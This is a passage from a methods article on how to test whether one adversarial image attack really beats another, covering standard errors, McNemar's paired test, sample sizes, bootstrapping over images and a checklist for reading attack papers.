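### Testing whether a difference is real

If an attack succeeds on 40% of 1,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} = 0.0155,$$

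or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 37% to 43%. If the same attack were tested on another 1,000 images, its success rate could easily change by a point or two.

A comparison of two rules can be more precise than this, because both attack the same images. Most images give the same result under either rule and carry no information about which is better. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the images whose outcome changes. If $b$ images succeed only under the new rule and $c$ only under the old one, then

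$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Suppose the new rule gains 58 images and loses 42. Its success rate is then 1.6 points higher, and $z = 16/\sqrt{100} = 1.6$. This difference is not significant at the 5% level, which requires $z$ to be at least 1.96. If the two rules were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time.

The same gain can be convincing or not, depending on how many images changed:

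| Images gained | Images lost | Gain (points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 1.6 | 2.41 |
| 58 | 42 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| 108 | 92 | 1.6 | 1.13 |

Papers rarely give these counts, and readers can't recover them from the two success rates. Releasing the outcome for each image would let readers count for themselves, but they can often make a rough check without it. In the 2025 test by Tao and colleagues with equal base steps, AdaGrad beat I-FGSM on Inception v3 by 0.8 points, or eight images out of 1,000. That difference would be significant only if the two attacks had different outcomes on at most 16 images, with AdaGrad alone succeeding on 12 and I-FGSM alone on 4. Two different step-size rules would probably have different outcomes on more images than that.

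If the 58-to-42 split reflects a real difference, and a tenth of the images change outcome, a test with 1,500 images would have about an even chance of detecting it, and one with about 3,000 would have an 80% chance. The usual 1,000 images are too few for gains of this size, but the 5,000 that Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Djilani and colleagues each used are enough.

Testing 1,000 images on six victims gives 6,000 outcomes, but these aren't independent, because an image that fools one victim is more likely to fool the others. To estimate the uncertainty of the average difference between the rules, the tester can draw 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference, keeping each image's outcomes for all six victims together. Repeating this many times shows how much the average difference varies. The result applies only to those six victims,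 so it's worth checking that the gain doesn't come from just one of them.

Attacks with random starts or random resizing also vary from run to run, and a few repeats will show by how much. Repeats don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of images, which can be larger. Djilani and colleagues report 2.20% success for the random-resizing attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points between runs. The standard error from using 5,000 images is about twice that, at 0.21 points.

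A study with ten rules and six victims allows 270 comparisons between pairs of rules, and about 13 would be significant at the 5% level even if all the rules were equally good. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance, usually the new rule against the tuned fixed step, averaged over the test victims.

### A checklist for reading a paper

- Find the budget, pixel scale, step size and number of iterations for every attack, and work out the total step length. If the baseline's step size is missing, it was probably the default.
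- Compare how many settings the authors tried for the new rule and for the baseline.
- Check whether they chose the settings on the same images or victims that appear in the results.
- Multiply the iterations by the gradients per iteration, the surrogates and the restarts. Equal iterations with unequal totals are not a fair comparison.
- Look for results at several iteration counts, and check whether the step size changed with them.
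- Recalculate any average that mixes the surrogate with the victims, or ordinary victims with defended ones.
- Compare the success rate on a defended model with that model's error rate on clean images.
- Find out which image the attack returns, and whether the choice depended on the victim's answer.
- Compare the sizes of the finished perturbations as well as the budgets.
- Look for a fixed rule with the same total step length. Without one, the gain may come from distance.
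- Convert the gain into a number of images. On a set of 1,000, treat a difference of one or two points as unproven unless the paper reports a paired test.
- Check the code and the names. PI-FGSM, for instance, is a patch-based attack in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues but a form of momentum in the tests of Zhao and colleagues.
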